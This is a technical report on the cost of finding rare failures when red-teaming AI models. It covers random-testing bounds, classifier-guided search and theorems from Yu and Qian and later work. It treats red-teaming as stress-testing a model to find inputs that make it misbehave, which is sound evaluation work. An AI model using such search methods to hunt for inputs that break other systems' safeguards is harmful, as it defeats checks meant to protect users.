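# Classifier-guided search for rare AI failures: query bounds and red-teaming budgets

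## What it costs to find a rare failure by random testing

Red-teaming is the practice of probing an AI model to find inputs that make it misbehave before its users run into them. Some failures are common and turn up within minutes. Others occur once in a hundred thousand or once in a million inputs, so a tester may never see them, but they still matter at scale. A service that answers 100 million requests a day, with a failure rate of one in a million, fails 100 times a day. To find such a failure, a tester can draw inputs at random and check every result, or can train a classifier that takes little compute to run, use it to predict which inputs look promising, and check those. Researchers in optimisation and software testing use random testing as the baseline for more sophisticated methods, so this report first covers how much testing it requires.

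A model takes an input, such as a prompt, and produces a response or a course of action. A judge, either a person or a program, decides whether the result counts as a failure. An input distribution sets how likely each input is, and the failure rate, p, is the probability that an input drawn from it produces a failure. A query is one run of the model on one input, followed by the judge's verdict, and testing effort is measured in queries. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a 2018 DeepMind study of simulated driving and humanoid agents, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues point out that running and supervising the agent usually takes far more resources than evaluating a neural network. Many models behave randomly, so the same input can fail on one run and pass on the next. In that case p averages over the model's randomness as well as the inputs, and the arithmetic stays the same.

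Random testing means drawing inputs independently from a fixed distribution, without using earlier results. Each query misses with probability 1 − p, so N queries all miss with probability (1 − p)^N, which for small p is very nearly e^(−pN). A tester who wants at least one failure with probability 1 − δ needs that number to be no larger than δ. Solving for N gives

N ≈ (1/p) ln(1/δ).

For p = one in a million and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so the tester needs about 3 million queries, from the formula ln(1/δ)/p. If a person takes a minute to judge each response, judging them all takes about 50,000 hours. *The Sampling-and-Learning Framework* (Yu and Qian, 2014) gives the same formula, up to a constant factor, for the query complexity of uniform random search, which is the number of queries the search needs to succeed with a stated probability.

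In this formula, the number of queries depends much more on how rare the failure is than on the chance of success required. Raising that chance from 95% to 99.9% increases the number from 3 million to 6.9 million, whereas a failure ten times rarer takes 30 million queries to find with a 95% chance.

The average wait for a first failure is 1/p, here one million queries, but the average hides a wide spread. Chen, Kuo and Merkel, in *On the statistical properties of the F-measure*, show that the number of random tests up to the first failure follows a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is almost as large as its mean. Half of all testers would hit the one-in-a-million failure within about 690,000 queries, and one in twenty would still have nothing after 3 million. After 2/p queries the chance of having seen no failure is e^(−2), or about 14%. (An appendix by Uesato and colleagues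 puts it above 50%, which contradicts the limit formula they give just before.)

### When nothing fails

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If the true rate were p, N random queries would all pass with probability (1 − p)^N, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about ln(20)/N, or roughly 3/N. So if N random queries produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/N at 95% confidence. Ten thousand queries without a failure rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000. They are almost no evidence against a rate of one in a million, since a model with that rate would pass the same test 99% of the time.

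The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that p lies below 3/N. That probability depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company needs a crash rate below one per 100 million miles, and they estimate that testing for this would take at least 100 million miles of driving. But 100 million miles is too few, because a car that crashes at exactly that rate would still have a 37% chance of finishing them without a crash. By the 3/N rule, 95% confidence requires about 300 million crash-free miles.

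### Three tasks that share a name

"Testing for rare failures" can mean finding one failure, finding every kind of failure, or estimating the failure rate, and these goals require very different numbers of tests.

The formula above gives the number of tests needed to find a single failure. One failure is enough to show that a model is unsafe to release, or to give its developers something to debug. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes two standard measures that software-testing researchers use for this search. The F-measure is the expected number of tests needed to find the first failure, which is 1/p for random testing. The P-measure is the probability that a set of N tests contains at least one failure, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N for random testing.

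Finding every kind of failure takes more queries than finding one, and the number depends mostly on the rarest kind. Suppose a system fails on one query in a million, and the failures come from ten unrelated defects, each with a rate of one in ten million. Three million random queries will probably reveal at least one defect, but seeing all ten with 95% probability takes about 53 million. Counting failures does not help here, because a hundred failures may all come from one defect. This is a main criticism of the E-measure, the expected number of failures a test set finds. Huang and colleagues found only one paper that used it among 131 empirical studies. The share of distinct faults that the tests uncover is a better measure.

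When the failure rate p is estimated by counting failures in random samples, the relative error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of failures seen. A standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which means about 100 million queries if the rate is one in a million. A search method that keeps returning to one part of the input space where failures are common will find them quickly but give no idea of the overall rate. Importance sampling (drawing from a distribution in which failures are common, then reweighting the results) can correct this, but only if the new distribution reaches all the kinds of failure that contribute to p.

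### Random over which inputs?

A model's failure rate depends on the distribution its inputs are drawn from, and "random testing" has two meanings that imply different distributions. Chen, Kuo and Liu (2009), in *Application of a Failure Driven Test Profile in Random Testing*, describe both in software engineering. Testers who want to assess reliability draw inputs from an operational profile, a distribution that reflects how people use the program. Testers who want to find bugs usually draw uniformly, giving every possible input the same chance. They note that neither distribution is designed to find failures efficiently.

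For a program that takes three numbers, uniformly drawn inputs may not differ much from the deployment distribution, the inputs that real users send. For a language model, the two distributions have almost nothing in common. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments the model reads), there are about 10^94 possible 20-token prompts, and nearly all of them are gibberish. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing about a model's failure rate in deployment from its failure rate on uniformly drawn strings. OpenAI samples from the deployment distribution when it draws real conversations at random.

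The formula for N and the 3/N rule hold under either meaning, provided that p refers to the distribution the tester sampled from. The proofs about guided search are more specific about the distribution. Yu and Qian use uniform search as their baseline. They scale the total volume of the input space to one and define the success probability of random search as the volume that the good inputs occupy.

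### What a guiding classifier changes

A guiding classifier is a learned model that takes little compute to run and predicts which inputs are likely to fail. The tester draws queries from the inputs it flags, which form the flagged region. The classifier can flag an input that does not fail (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative).

Two quantities describe how useful it is. The size of the flagged region, s, is its share of the input distribution. Recall on failures, r, is the share of the failure rate that lies inside the region. A random draw from the region fails with probability rp/s, so guided queries hit failures more often than random ones by the factor r/s. This factor is the lift, and the cost of finding one failure becomes

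N ≈ (1/p)(s/r) ln(1/δ).

If a classifier flags 1% of inputs and catches half of the failures, its lift is 50. At p = one in a million, one flagged input in 20,000 fails, so testing only flagged inputs cuts the queries needed for a 95% chance of finding a failure from 3 million to 60,000.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to lift when failures are rare. This classifier is terrible by ordinary standards, because it is wrong on about 1% of all inputs and more than 99.99% of what it flags is harmless. A classifier that never flags anything is wrong on only one input in a million, but it is useless for finding failures. False positives enlarge the flagged region and dilute the search, which more queries can make up for. False negatives leave failures outside that region, and if the classifier misses all of them, no number of queries inside the region will find one.

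If a guided query takes c times the resources of a random one, guidance helps only when its lift exceeds c, and the lift must be higher still to make up for the resources spent on the classifier's training data. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, proved a similar result for systematic testing. If each systematic test takes more than a certain amount of time, random testing does better on average, whether the goal is to reach a given level of confidence in the program or to find the most errors in a fixed time.

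### How much a classifier can learn from m examples

A guiding classifier is trained on labelled examples, and each label that comes from the tested model requires a query. PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", is the theory that relates the number of examples to the error a learner can guarantee. "Approximately" means the classifier may have a small error rate on new inputs, and "probably" means there is a small chance that the guarantee fails because the training sample was unrepresentative.

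The guarantee depends on how flexible the family of possible classifiers is. This is usually measured by the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, d, which is the largest number of points that the family can split into positives and negatives in every possible way. Intervals on a line have d = 2, because an interval can pick out any subset of two points but, given three points, it cannot include the outer two and leave out the middle one. For spheres in n dimensions, d is n + 1. A more flexible family can fit more patterns, including accidental ones, so a good fit to the training data is weaker evidence that the classifier has found the real pattern.

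In the version that Yu and Qian use, a classifier that makes no mistakes on m random training examples has, with high probability, a true error rate of roughly d/m, ignoring constants and logarithms. Doubling the data halves that error rate. If the classifier does make training mistakes, its true error may exceed its training error by an amount that shrinks as the square root of d/m, so halving the gap takes four times the data. Both guarantees hold for new inputs from the same distribution as the training examples.

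When the theory is applied directly to rare failures, bringing the error down to one in a million, the failure rate itself, takes on the order of 10 million labels for a family with d = 10. That is more than random testing would have needed to find the failure. A crude classifier with an error of 1% needs far fewer labels, about 1,000 by the rough rule and well over 10,000 once the constants and logarithms are included. But a sample of 20,000 random inputs has only a 2% chance of containing even one failure, so the training data will most likely contain only passes. A classifier that flags nothing fits such data perfectly and easily satisfies the PAC guarantee, but its recall is zero because it misses every failure.

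The guarantee limits the classifier's average error over all inputs, but not where the errors fall. When failures are this rare, the classifier could misclassify every one of them and still meet the guarantee. It therefore has to learn from something more common than the failure itself, such as near misses or the failures of a weaker model, and the tester has to hope that what it learns also applies to the rare failure.

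### Why guidance needs information

If failures are scattered with no pattern, a region that covers 1% of the inputs contains on average 1% of the failures, however the tester chose it, so the lift is 1. The No Free Lunch theorem, which Yu and Qian cite, generalizes this. With no prior knowledge of the problem, any two evolutionary search algorithms perform equally well, at least on discrete spaces. The same problem arises in partition testing, where software testers divide a program's inputs into classes and test some from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) found in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that the divisions add little over random sampling unless they are narrowly based on the failures the tester expects.

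A tester who knows that failures cluster, but not where, has more to go on than one with no information and less than one with a good classifier. Software researchers have studied this case closely. In numerical programs, failing inputs often form solid blocks or strips, and adaptive random testing exploits this pattern by spreading its tests out. The best-known version draws several random candidates and runs the one farthest from every earlier test, because the neighbours of a passing input will probably pass too. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) reports that this version usually needed 30–50% fewer tests than random testing to reach the first failure on 12 numerical programs with planted errors.

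Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, calculated the most a tester can gain from knowing the shape, size and orientation of a failing region but not its location, which is equally likely to be anywhere. The best strategy is then to run a regular grid of tests, in any order, spaced so that one of them must land in the region. The expected number of tests to the first failure is still at least half that of random testing with replacement, and this limit also holds for several failing regions.

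The simplest case shows the factor of two. Suppose the failing region fills one millionth of the space and a million grid points cover the space, so exactly one of them fails. A tester working through the grid reaches that point after about 500,000 tests on average. Random testing needs a million on average because it can land near the same spot twice. The factor of two applies to averages, though. For a 95% chance of finding the failure, the grid takes 950,000 tests and random testing takes 3 million.

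Even this gain is doubtful where failures are very rare. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, objected that the published evidence came from simulations and from case studies with unreasonably high failure rates. The survey by Huang and colleagues supports their objection to the simulations: of 70 papers that simulated failures, more than half used no failure rate below 1 in 2,000, and only one used a rate as low as 1 in 100,000. The method also chooses each test by its distance from all earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the number of tests. It works best when inputs have few dimensions and failing regions are compact, and a tester can't count on either with text prompts.

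The 2008 paper's theorem is narrower than its title suggests, because it does not cover methods that have some information about where the failures are. *A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) concludes that using even partial knowledge of location, such as which parts of the input space are more likely to fail, is a very promising direction. A guiding classifier supplies this kind of knowledge, so the factor-of-two limit does not apply to a search that uses one. How far the search can exceed that limit depends on where the classifier makes mistakes.

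## The 2014 theorem: polynomial speedup when classifier errors are independent of the target

Yu and Qian proved bounds on how much a guiding classifier can speed up a search, in a paper for a July 2014 conference on evolutionary computation in Beijing. Evolutionary algorithms look for good solutions by trying many candidates, keeping the better ones and producing new candidates that resemble them. Yu and Qian treat this as learning, in which the algorithm builds a model of where the good solutions lie and then samples from there. When the model is a classifier, the algorithm searches in the same way as a tester guided by a classifier, so the bounds apply to both.

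The speedup depends on what the tester can assume about the classifier's errors. Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a useful speedup. If the errors are independent of the inputs sought, there is a limited speedup. If the classifier also never flags a bad input, the speedup can be very large.

### The algorithm

The algorithm needs each query to return a score between 0 and 1 rather than a yes-or-no verdict. It looks for low scores, so a tester would assign 0 to the worst failure and 1 to a harmless response. The search succeeds when it finds an input that scores at most α*, the target level. The target is the set of all such inputs. Random testing here means sampling inputs uniformly, so the failure rate p is the target's share of the input space.

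The search then runs in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of inputs uniformly at random and score them.
2. Set a threshold well above α*. Label the inputs that score at or below it "good" and the rest "bad".
3. Train a classifier on these labels. The inputs it predicts to be good form the flagged region.
4. Draw a new batch. Each input comes from the flagged region with probability λ, and from the whole space with probability 1 − λ.
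5. Score the new batch, lower the threshold, and repeat from step 2 using only the new batch. After the last round, return the input with the lowest score seen.

The thresholds supply the near misses that the classifier needs. If one input in ten satisfies a threshold, a batch of a thousand gives the classifier about a hundred good examples. Each later threshold marks out a smaller good region around the target.

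### Theorem 1: the cost of a mixed search

Let q be the average probability that a draw from the flagged region hits the target. Theorem 1 states that, up to a constant factor, the search succeeds with probability 1 − δ after

m₀ + max{ ln(1/δ) / ((1 − λ)p + λq), M } queries.

Here m₀ is the size of the first batch, and M is the number of queries it takes to train classifiers good enough to reach q. The denominator is the chance that a single query succeeds. A uniform draw hits the target with probability p, a guided draw hits it with probability q, and λ sets the mix of the two. The proof multiplies the chances that each query misses, as in the formula for random testing. The theorem takes the larger of the two query counts rather than their sum because each batch is used both to search for the target and to train the next classifier.

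With the previous section's classifier, which has a lift of 50, and p = one in a million, guided draws alone need 60,000 queries for a 95% chance of success. Mixing in uniform draws with λ = 0.5 raises this to about 118,000 but gives the tester some protection against a bad classifier. If the classifier misses the target completely, guided draws alone will never succeed, while the mixed search needs 6 million queries, twice as many as random testing.

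The uniform draws also keep the training data representative. The learning guarantee applies to the distribution that produced the training examples, which is the mixture after the first round. Yu and Qian show that the classifier's error on uniform inputs is at most 1/(1 − λ) times its error on the mixture, a bound that becomes useless as λ approaches 1.

### Theorem 2: why accuracy alone buys nothing

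Theorem 1 leaves q unknown, and Theorem 2 tries to bound it using the classifier's error rate. Let g be the size of the good region in a given round, and let ε be the share of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If the tester draws uniformly within the flagged region, a guided draw succeeds with probability at least

(p − 2ε) / (g + ε).

The full theorem averages this over the rounds, allows for a small chance that the learning guarantee fails, and subtracts a penalty if the draws within the flagged region are not uniform. The denominator is the largest the flagged region can be, since false positives can add at most ε to the good region. The numerator assumes the worst about where the mistakes fall, namely that they all land on the target. (The factor of two is slack in the proof. The target lies inside the good region, so every target input that the classifier misses counts as an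 error, and p − ε would do.)

The bound is positive only if ε is below p/2. If p is one in a million and a classifier identifies a good region of 1% with 1% error, the formula gives a success probability of at least −1, which is true of any probability. A sharper proof could not fix this, because a classifier that misses the whole target and is right about everything else has an error of only p, and draws from its flagged region never succeed.

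A tester could try to train the classifier until its error is below p/2. Reaching error ε takes roughly d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension, so this would take about 2d/p queries, at least twice the average number for random testing.

A better learning algorithm would not make this plan work. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) proved that about (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, up to a constant factor, for a learner that takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. Older lower bounds show that no learner can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. One of those bounds, ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ), is almost exactly (2/p) ln(1/δ) at ε = p/2, which is twice as many examples as random testing needs at the same confidence. A tester who drew that many training examples at random would almost certainly find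 a failure among them.

Learners that must choose a classifier from a fixed family can need even more data. According to the summary of known results in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), their sample requirement has an extra factor of log(1/ε), which is unavoidable in general. Yu and Qian's examples use learners of this type, so their bounds include this factor.

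### Error-target independence

To get a useful guarantee, Yu and Qian also assume error-target independence, which means that for an input drawn uniformly at random, whether the classifier is wrong about it is independent of whether it lies in the target. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of all inputs is then also wrong on 1% of the target, so it flags the other 99% of the target.

Lemma 3 gives the result. Under independence, a guided draw succeeds with probability at least

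p(1 − ε) / (g + ε).

Recall on the target is 1 − ε and the flagged region has size at most g + ε, so the lift is at least (1 − ε)/(g + ε). For the classifier with 1% error and a good region of 1%, the lift is at least 49.5, whereas Theorem 2 guaranteed nothing.

The proof requires only that the classifier err no more often on the target than elsewhere, which is a weaker condition than independence. It is reasonable to hope for this when the score changes smoothly from one input to the next, because the classifier is then most likely to err near the edge of the good region, where inputs score just above or just below the threshold. If the target lies deep inside that region, most of the errors fall outside it.

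The hope is much weaker if the target is a small pocket away from the other good inputs. If p is one in a million and the good region covers 1% of inputs, the target makes up only one in 10,000 good inputs. A classifier that learns the rest of the region well can miss the pocket entirely, and its error rate will be only one in a million higher than if it had caught it.

Later researchers have criticised the assumption. Hashimoto, Yadlowsky and Duchi (2018), in *Derivative free optimization via repeated classification*, objected that a classifier that never errs near the optimum makes the problem trivial. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Acceleration for Classification-Based Derivative-Free Optimization*, argued that what matters is how much of the target the flagged region covers.

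### Why the speedup stays polynomial

According to Proposition 1, if uniform search needs a super-polynomial number of queries, then in the worst case so does classifier-guided search under independence, provided the classifier's error falls no faster than about 1/m with m training examples. A super-polynomial number, such as 2ⁿ, grows faster than every polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the quantities that make the problem harder, which here are the number of dimensions n, the precision 1/α* and the confidence 1/δ. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow no faster than some polynomial in such quantities.

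With a polynomial number of training queries, the learner's error ε can't be smaller than one over a polynomial. In the worst case the errors are false positives, so the flagged region has size at least ε, however small the good region is. If the good region has size p, each guided draw succeeds with probability at most about p/ε. Since p is smaller than one over any polynomial and dividing by ε increases it by at most a polynomial factor, p/ε is still smaller than one over any polynomial.

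Suppose p is 10⁻³⁰, d is 10 and the tester spends a million queries on training. By the rough rule, the classifier's error is about one in 100,000, so it speeds up the search by a factor of up to 100,000, which still leaves about 10²⁵ queries.

### The sphere example

Yu and Qian work out the speedup for a simple family of problems. The inputs are points in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length one, and the score is the squared distance to a hidden point, divided by n. For any threshold, the good region is a ball around the hidden point (Yu and Qian call it a sphere). The classifier looks for a sphere that fits the training labels, and the family of spheres has a VC dimension of n + 1.

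The volume of a ball grows as the n-th power of its radius. Up to constants, the target has volume (α*)^(n/2), which is 10⁻¹⁰ for n = 10 and α* = 0.01. Uniform search therefore needs about 10¹⁰ ln(1/δ) queries.

Proposition 2 shows that guided search under independence takes (1/α*)^((n−1)/2) queries, times logarithmic factors, which is 10⁹ before the logarithms. The procedure in the proof halves the threshold and the permitted error each round, and stops when the error reaches √α*, which is 10% in this example. A classifier with 10% error can have a lift of up to about ten, which accounts for the missing factor of ten.

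The logarithmic factors cancel much of this gain. At 95% confidence, the stated bound multiplies 10⁹ by about 120, which makes it worse than uniform search. An earlier line of the proof gives a tighter bound because it counts the queries for searching and learning separately. Under that bound, the search takes about 10¹⁰ queries, compared with 3 × 10¹⁰ for uniform search, a speedup of about threefold. The speedup grows with the precision, and the same formula puts it at about 100 when α* is one in a million.

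These numbers show how the number of queries scales, not how many a real search would take. Yu and Qian drop a constant that is about 255,000 when n = 10. With it included, the hit rate of uniform search is about one in 40,000 rather than one in 10 billion, provided the ball fits inside the cube.

A second family of problems, the spike functions, adds local optima. As a point moves away from the hidden optimum, its score rises by 0.1, falls by 0.05, rises again, and so on. The good region for a loose threshold can include separate shells around the optimum, and a single sphere will also include the bad points between them. Once the threshold drops below 0.05, only the central ball is left and a sphere fits it exactly. Despite the early mistakes, Proposition 3 gives the same speedup as for the smooth problem, a factor of about 1/√α* divided by a logarithm.

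### One-sided error

Under independence alone, false positives set the limit on speed. They can fill a region of size ε that does not shrink when the threshold does. Yu and Qian therefore add a second condition, one-sided error: the classifier may miss good inputs but never flags a bad one. The flagged region then lies wholly inside the good region, and Lemma 6 improves the chance of success per guided draw to at least

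p(1 − ε) / g.

As the threshold approaches the target level, g approaches p and this probability approaches 1 − ε. Even a poor classifier is enough, because Proposition 5 requires only an error rate of one half, which takes a number of examples proportional to n in each round. The number of rounds is log₂(1/α*), or about seven for α* = 0.01. The total number of examples is proportional to log(1/α*) × (ln(1/δ) + n), which is about 86 for n = 10 and 95% confidence.

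| Search on the sphere problem, n = 10, α* = 0.01 | Queries, constants dropped |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 10¹⁰ × ln(1/δ) |
| Guided, with independence | 10⁹ × logarithmic factors |
| Guided, with independence and active learning | about 460 |
| Guided, with independence and one-sided error | about 86 |

The drop from 10⁹ to 86 depends on conditions that are very hard to meet and, taken literally, contradict each other. Independence must hold for every target level, including the current threshold. At that level the target is the whole good region, so independence requires only a share g of the classifier's errors to fall inside it, while one-sided error requires all of them to. Both can be true only if the good region fills the whole space or the classifier makes no errors. The proof uses independence only for the final target, so the contradiction doesn't arise until the last round, when the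 threshold and the target level coincide.

The proof also allows very few training examples. Halving the threshold shrinks the good region by a factor of 2^(n/2), which is 32 when n = 10 and about a million when n = 40. Even if the previous classifier had found its good region exactly, only one guided draw in 32, or one in a million, would land in the next one. In high dimensions, a batch whose size is proportional to n would usually contain no good examples, and the two conditions then amount to assuming that the classifier gets the region right anyway. Halving the good region's volume each round, rather than the threshold, solves this part of the problem. When n = 10, this takes 33 rounds instead of seven, but the same formula still gives a total of only about 430 queries.

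It is also unclear how to build a classifier that never flags a bad input. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) discusses a method from learning theory called the closure rule, which flags an input only if every candidate region that contains all the good examples also contains that input. The true good region is one of these candidates, so the rule cannot produce a false positive. But the set it flags may not belong to the family of classifiers. For instance, the overlap of several spheres is usually not a sphere. The tester also can't just use the smallest sphere around the good examples, because part of it can fall outside the true region when the examples lie near the edge.

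Yu and Qian assume that a suitable sphere learner exists. For practical use, they suggest cost-sensitive classifiers trained with a very large penalty for false positives. The penalty makes false positives rarer but doesn't rule them out, and it also makes the classifier more likely to flag very little.

### The active-learning route

Proposition 4 gets a large speedup without one-sided error by using active learning, which can need far fewer labels because the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. Suppose all points on a line to the right of some unknown boundary are good. A learner given random labelled points needs about 1/ε of them to locate the boundary to within ε. An active learner can test the middle point, discard the half that cannot contain the boundary, and repeat, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε) labels. For an error of one in a million, that is about 20 labels instead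 of about a million.

Some families of classifiers in many dimensions allow the same saving. *Analysis of Perceptron-Based Active Learning* (Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni, 2009), which Yu and Qian cite, proves that about d log(1/ε) labels are enough to learn a linear separator when the data are uniform on a sphere. If a learner could do this for the good regions of the sphere problem, it could reduce its error to the size of the good region with few queries, and false positives would no longer dominate the flagged region. If the classifier's errors were also independent of the target, the total number of queries would be proportional to log(1/α*) × (ln(1/δ) + n log(1/α*)), or about 460 in the example.

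The saving is hard to get when good inputs are rare. In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, Dasgupta explains that the best results in the field are for separators that pass through the centre of the sphere. These split the sphere into equal halves, so a few random labels are enough to find both kinds of point. He contrasts them with an unknown interval, on a line, containing only a small share ε of the inputs. The interval could be in any of 1/ε separate places, and a query in the wrong place rules out only that one. For a one-in-a-million interval, the learner has to try about half a million places for an even chance of finding it. Once it has one good point, it can find each end by repeated halving with about 20 labels.

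Scores and falling thresholds reduce this problem, because each good region lies inside the previous one and the learner never has to find a tiny region from scratch. A tester who has only pass-or-fail verdicts lacks this advantage. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) reviews further lower bounds on active learning and a result that a learner can keep the exponential saving in general if it is allowed to abstain on some inputs.

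### The best trade-off under independence

In the sphere example, the proof's formulas give about 1,100 queries for learning and about 10 billion for searching. A tester would do better to train the classifier longer, since a smaller error means a smaller flagged region to search. The best split between learning and searching follows from Lemma 3 and the rough learning rule, although Yu and Qian do not derive it.

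Suppose the threshold is tight enough that the good region is small compared with ε. The flagged region then has a size of about ε and contains nearly all of the target, so finding one failure takes about ε/p queries on average. Training the classifier to that error takes about d/ε. The total is

d/ε + ε/p.

A smaller ε makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, at ε = √(dp), and the total is then

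2√(d/p).

For p = one in a million and d = 100, the best error rate is 1%. Training and searching take 10,000 queries each, or 20,000 in total, compared with 1,000,000 for random testing. In the sphere example, the same formula gives about 660,000 queries, far below the 10⁹ of Proposition 2.

These figures leave out logarithms and constants. With natural logarithms and the constants in Yu and Qian's learning lemma, the best error for p = one in a million and d = 100 rises to about 4%, and the total rises to about 80,000 queries. That is still about a twelfth of what random testing needs. A larger good region also increases the number of queries. At 1% error, a good region that covers 1% of inputs can double the size of the flagged region, and so double the queries needed to search it.

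Because of the square root, the advantage grows as failures become rarer. If p falls by a factor of 100, random testing takes 100 times as many queries and guided search only ten times as many. The speedup is consistent with Proposition 1, since the square root of a super-polynomial number of queries is still super-polynomial.

The advantage shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible. Guided search needs 2√(dp) times as many queries as random testing, a ratio that reaches 1 when d = 1/(4p). For a failure rate of one in a million, that is a VC dimension of 250,000. The best error rate at that point is 50%, so the classifier is no better than a coin toss. The limit on d is proportional to 1/p, so rarer failures allow more flexible classifiers.

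### The classifier that flags nothing

All of these gains depend on independence, and a classifier that flags nothing violates it as badly as possible. If the tester labels only the failures as good, this classifier's accuracy is 1 − p, the figure that *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives for any predictor that always chooses the common class. If its errors were independent of the target, it would be wrong on only a share p of the failures, but it is wrong on all of them and on nothing else.

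Learners often arrive at something close to this classifier when good examples are scarce. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) reviews evidence that under extreme imbalance a model may become a trivial predictor of the majority class. One cause is that neural networks adjust their parameters in many small steps, and examples of the majority class dominate the early steps.

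Some algorithms return the all-negative classifier by design. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes an active learner for intervals on a line. It spends half its label budget on random points, and if they are all negative, it stops and returns that classifier. To see at least one positive with probability 1 − δ, it needs (1/w) ln(1/δ) random points, where w is the share of inputs inside the interval. Random testing needs the same number, and the learner's total budget is twice that, (2/w) ln(1/δ). Hanneke writes that this dependence on w is unavoidable.

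Near misses help only if the training batch contains enough of them. In the last round of the sphere proof, with constants dropped, the good region fills about one part in 100,000 of the cube, and the proof requires a classifier error of at most 10%. A classifier that flags nothing has an error of one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times smaller than the limit. The same can happen in the trade-off for p = one in a million and d = 100. If the good region covers 0.1% of inputs and the tester draws the 10,000 training examples uniformly, only about ten of them are good. A classifier that flags nothing then has an error of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% allowed, so only the independence condition rules it out.

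So the condition rules out the mistake that a learner with few good examples is most likely to make. Yu and Qian write that "how to satisfy the conditions is a non-trivial practical issue". Their 2016 sequel, *Derivative-Free Optimization via Classification*, describes the earlier theory as "only roughly touched" and replaces strict independence with a measure of how far a classifier departs from it.

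## Later proofs that measure or avoid the independence condition

The 2014 theorem requires exact error-target independence, so it does not cover a classifier that only comes close. *Derivative-Free Optimization via Classification*, which Yu and Qian wrote with Yi-Qi Hu in 2016, makes the bound depend on how far a classifier departs from independence. In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues instead changed the search so that it can recover from some mistakes about the target, and showed how to train a classifier that avoids making them.

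### θ-dependence and the shrinking rate

The 2016 paper introduces two quantities. The first, θ, is the largest gap between the classifier's error rate on the target and its error rate on all inputs, across all rounds and target levels. Independence means θ = 0. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of all inputs and 31% of the target, θ is at least 0.3.

The second quantity is the shrinking rate, γ, which limits false positives. It is the smallest number such that the flagged region is never more than γ times as large as the good region. A classifier with one-sided error has a γ of at most 1, and a larger γ allows some false positives.

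Together they bound the lift. If the classifier is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, it misses at most a share ε + θ of the target, so its recall is at least 1 − ε − θ. The flagged region has size at most γg, where g is the size of the good region. Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper puts these into the formula for a search that mixes guided and uniform draws. Up to a constant factor, the number of queries is at most

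(1/p) ln(1/δ) / [(1 − λ) + λA],

where λ is the share of guided draws and A is the average over the rounds of (1 − ε − θ)/(γg).

If the classifier has 1% error and the good region covers 1% of inputs, the flagged region covers at most 2% of inputs, so γ is at most 2. With θ = 0, the lift is at least 49.5, the same as under strict independence. With θ = 0.5, the classifier may miss up to 51% of the target, and the lift is at least 24.5. This moderate dependence therefore roughly doubles the upper bound on the tester's expected number of queries.

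The classifier that flags nothing misses the whole target, so θ = 1 − ε and the numerator in this formula is zero. Only the uniform draws then contribute to the bound. If they make up 5% of the total, the bound is 20 times what random testing needs.

### Polynomial time, and the assumption behind it

The 2014 paper showed that under independence alone, guidance cannot turn a super-polynomial search into a polynomial one. The 2016 paper proves that it can if the score satisfies Local Lipschitz continuity, which requires that at distance D from the best input x*, the score exceeds the minimum by at least L₂D^β₂ and at most L₁D^β₁, for some positive constants. The upper limit rules out targets that are isolated spikes, and the lower limit rules out wide plateaus too flat to guide the search. The squared distance in the sphere example satisfies both. For such functions, the number of queries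 is polynomial in the dimension and the precision, provided that θ is below 1, γ is bounded and the classifier's error falls about as fast as 1/m with m training examples.

The change comes from fixing the shrinking rate γ, which forces the false positives that set the limit in the 2014 proof to shrink along with the good region. In the last round, when the threshold reaches the target level, g equals p and a guided draw succeeds with probability at least (1 − ε − θ)/γ. With ε = 0.1, θ = 0.5 and γ = 10, this probability is at least 4%, or an average of at least one failure per 25 guided queries, however rare the failure is.

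This is a strong assumption. For a good region of one in 10 billion, γ = 10 means that the classifier may flag no more than one input in a billion. In the earlier example, a million training examples reduced the classifier's error only to about one in 100,000, so its γ could be as high as 100,000. Han and colleagues similarly object that the good region shrinks so fast as the threshold falls that training can rarely keep γ small. The requirement on θ is also stronger than it looks, because the numerator is positive only if ε is below 1 − θ. A θ very close to 1 therefore requires a classifier with almost no errors.

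The speed of the search depends heavily on the classifier, so a tester can't conclude from the score function alone that the search will be fast. Suppose the inputs are strings of n bits, and one string scores 0 while all the others score 1. This function meets the paper's condition for discrete spaces, with L₁ = 1, L₂ = 1/n and both exponents equal to 1. But the score gives no hint of where the failing string is, so any search needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ queries on average to find it. The theorem still holds because no learner could keep θ and γ within fixed limits on such a problem.

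### RACOS

RACOS, short for randomized coordinate shrinking, is the algorithm that the 2016 paper designed to keep θ and γ small. Its classifier is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In the experiments each batch has 100 inputs, and only the one with the best score counts as good. To build a box, the algorithm does the following:

1. Start with the whole space.
2. Pick a dimension and a bad input at random. Cut the box at a random point between the good input and the bad one along that dimension, and keep the side with the good input.
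3. Repeat until no bad input is left in the box.
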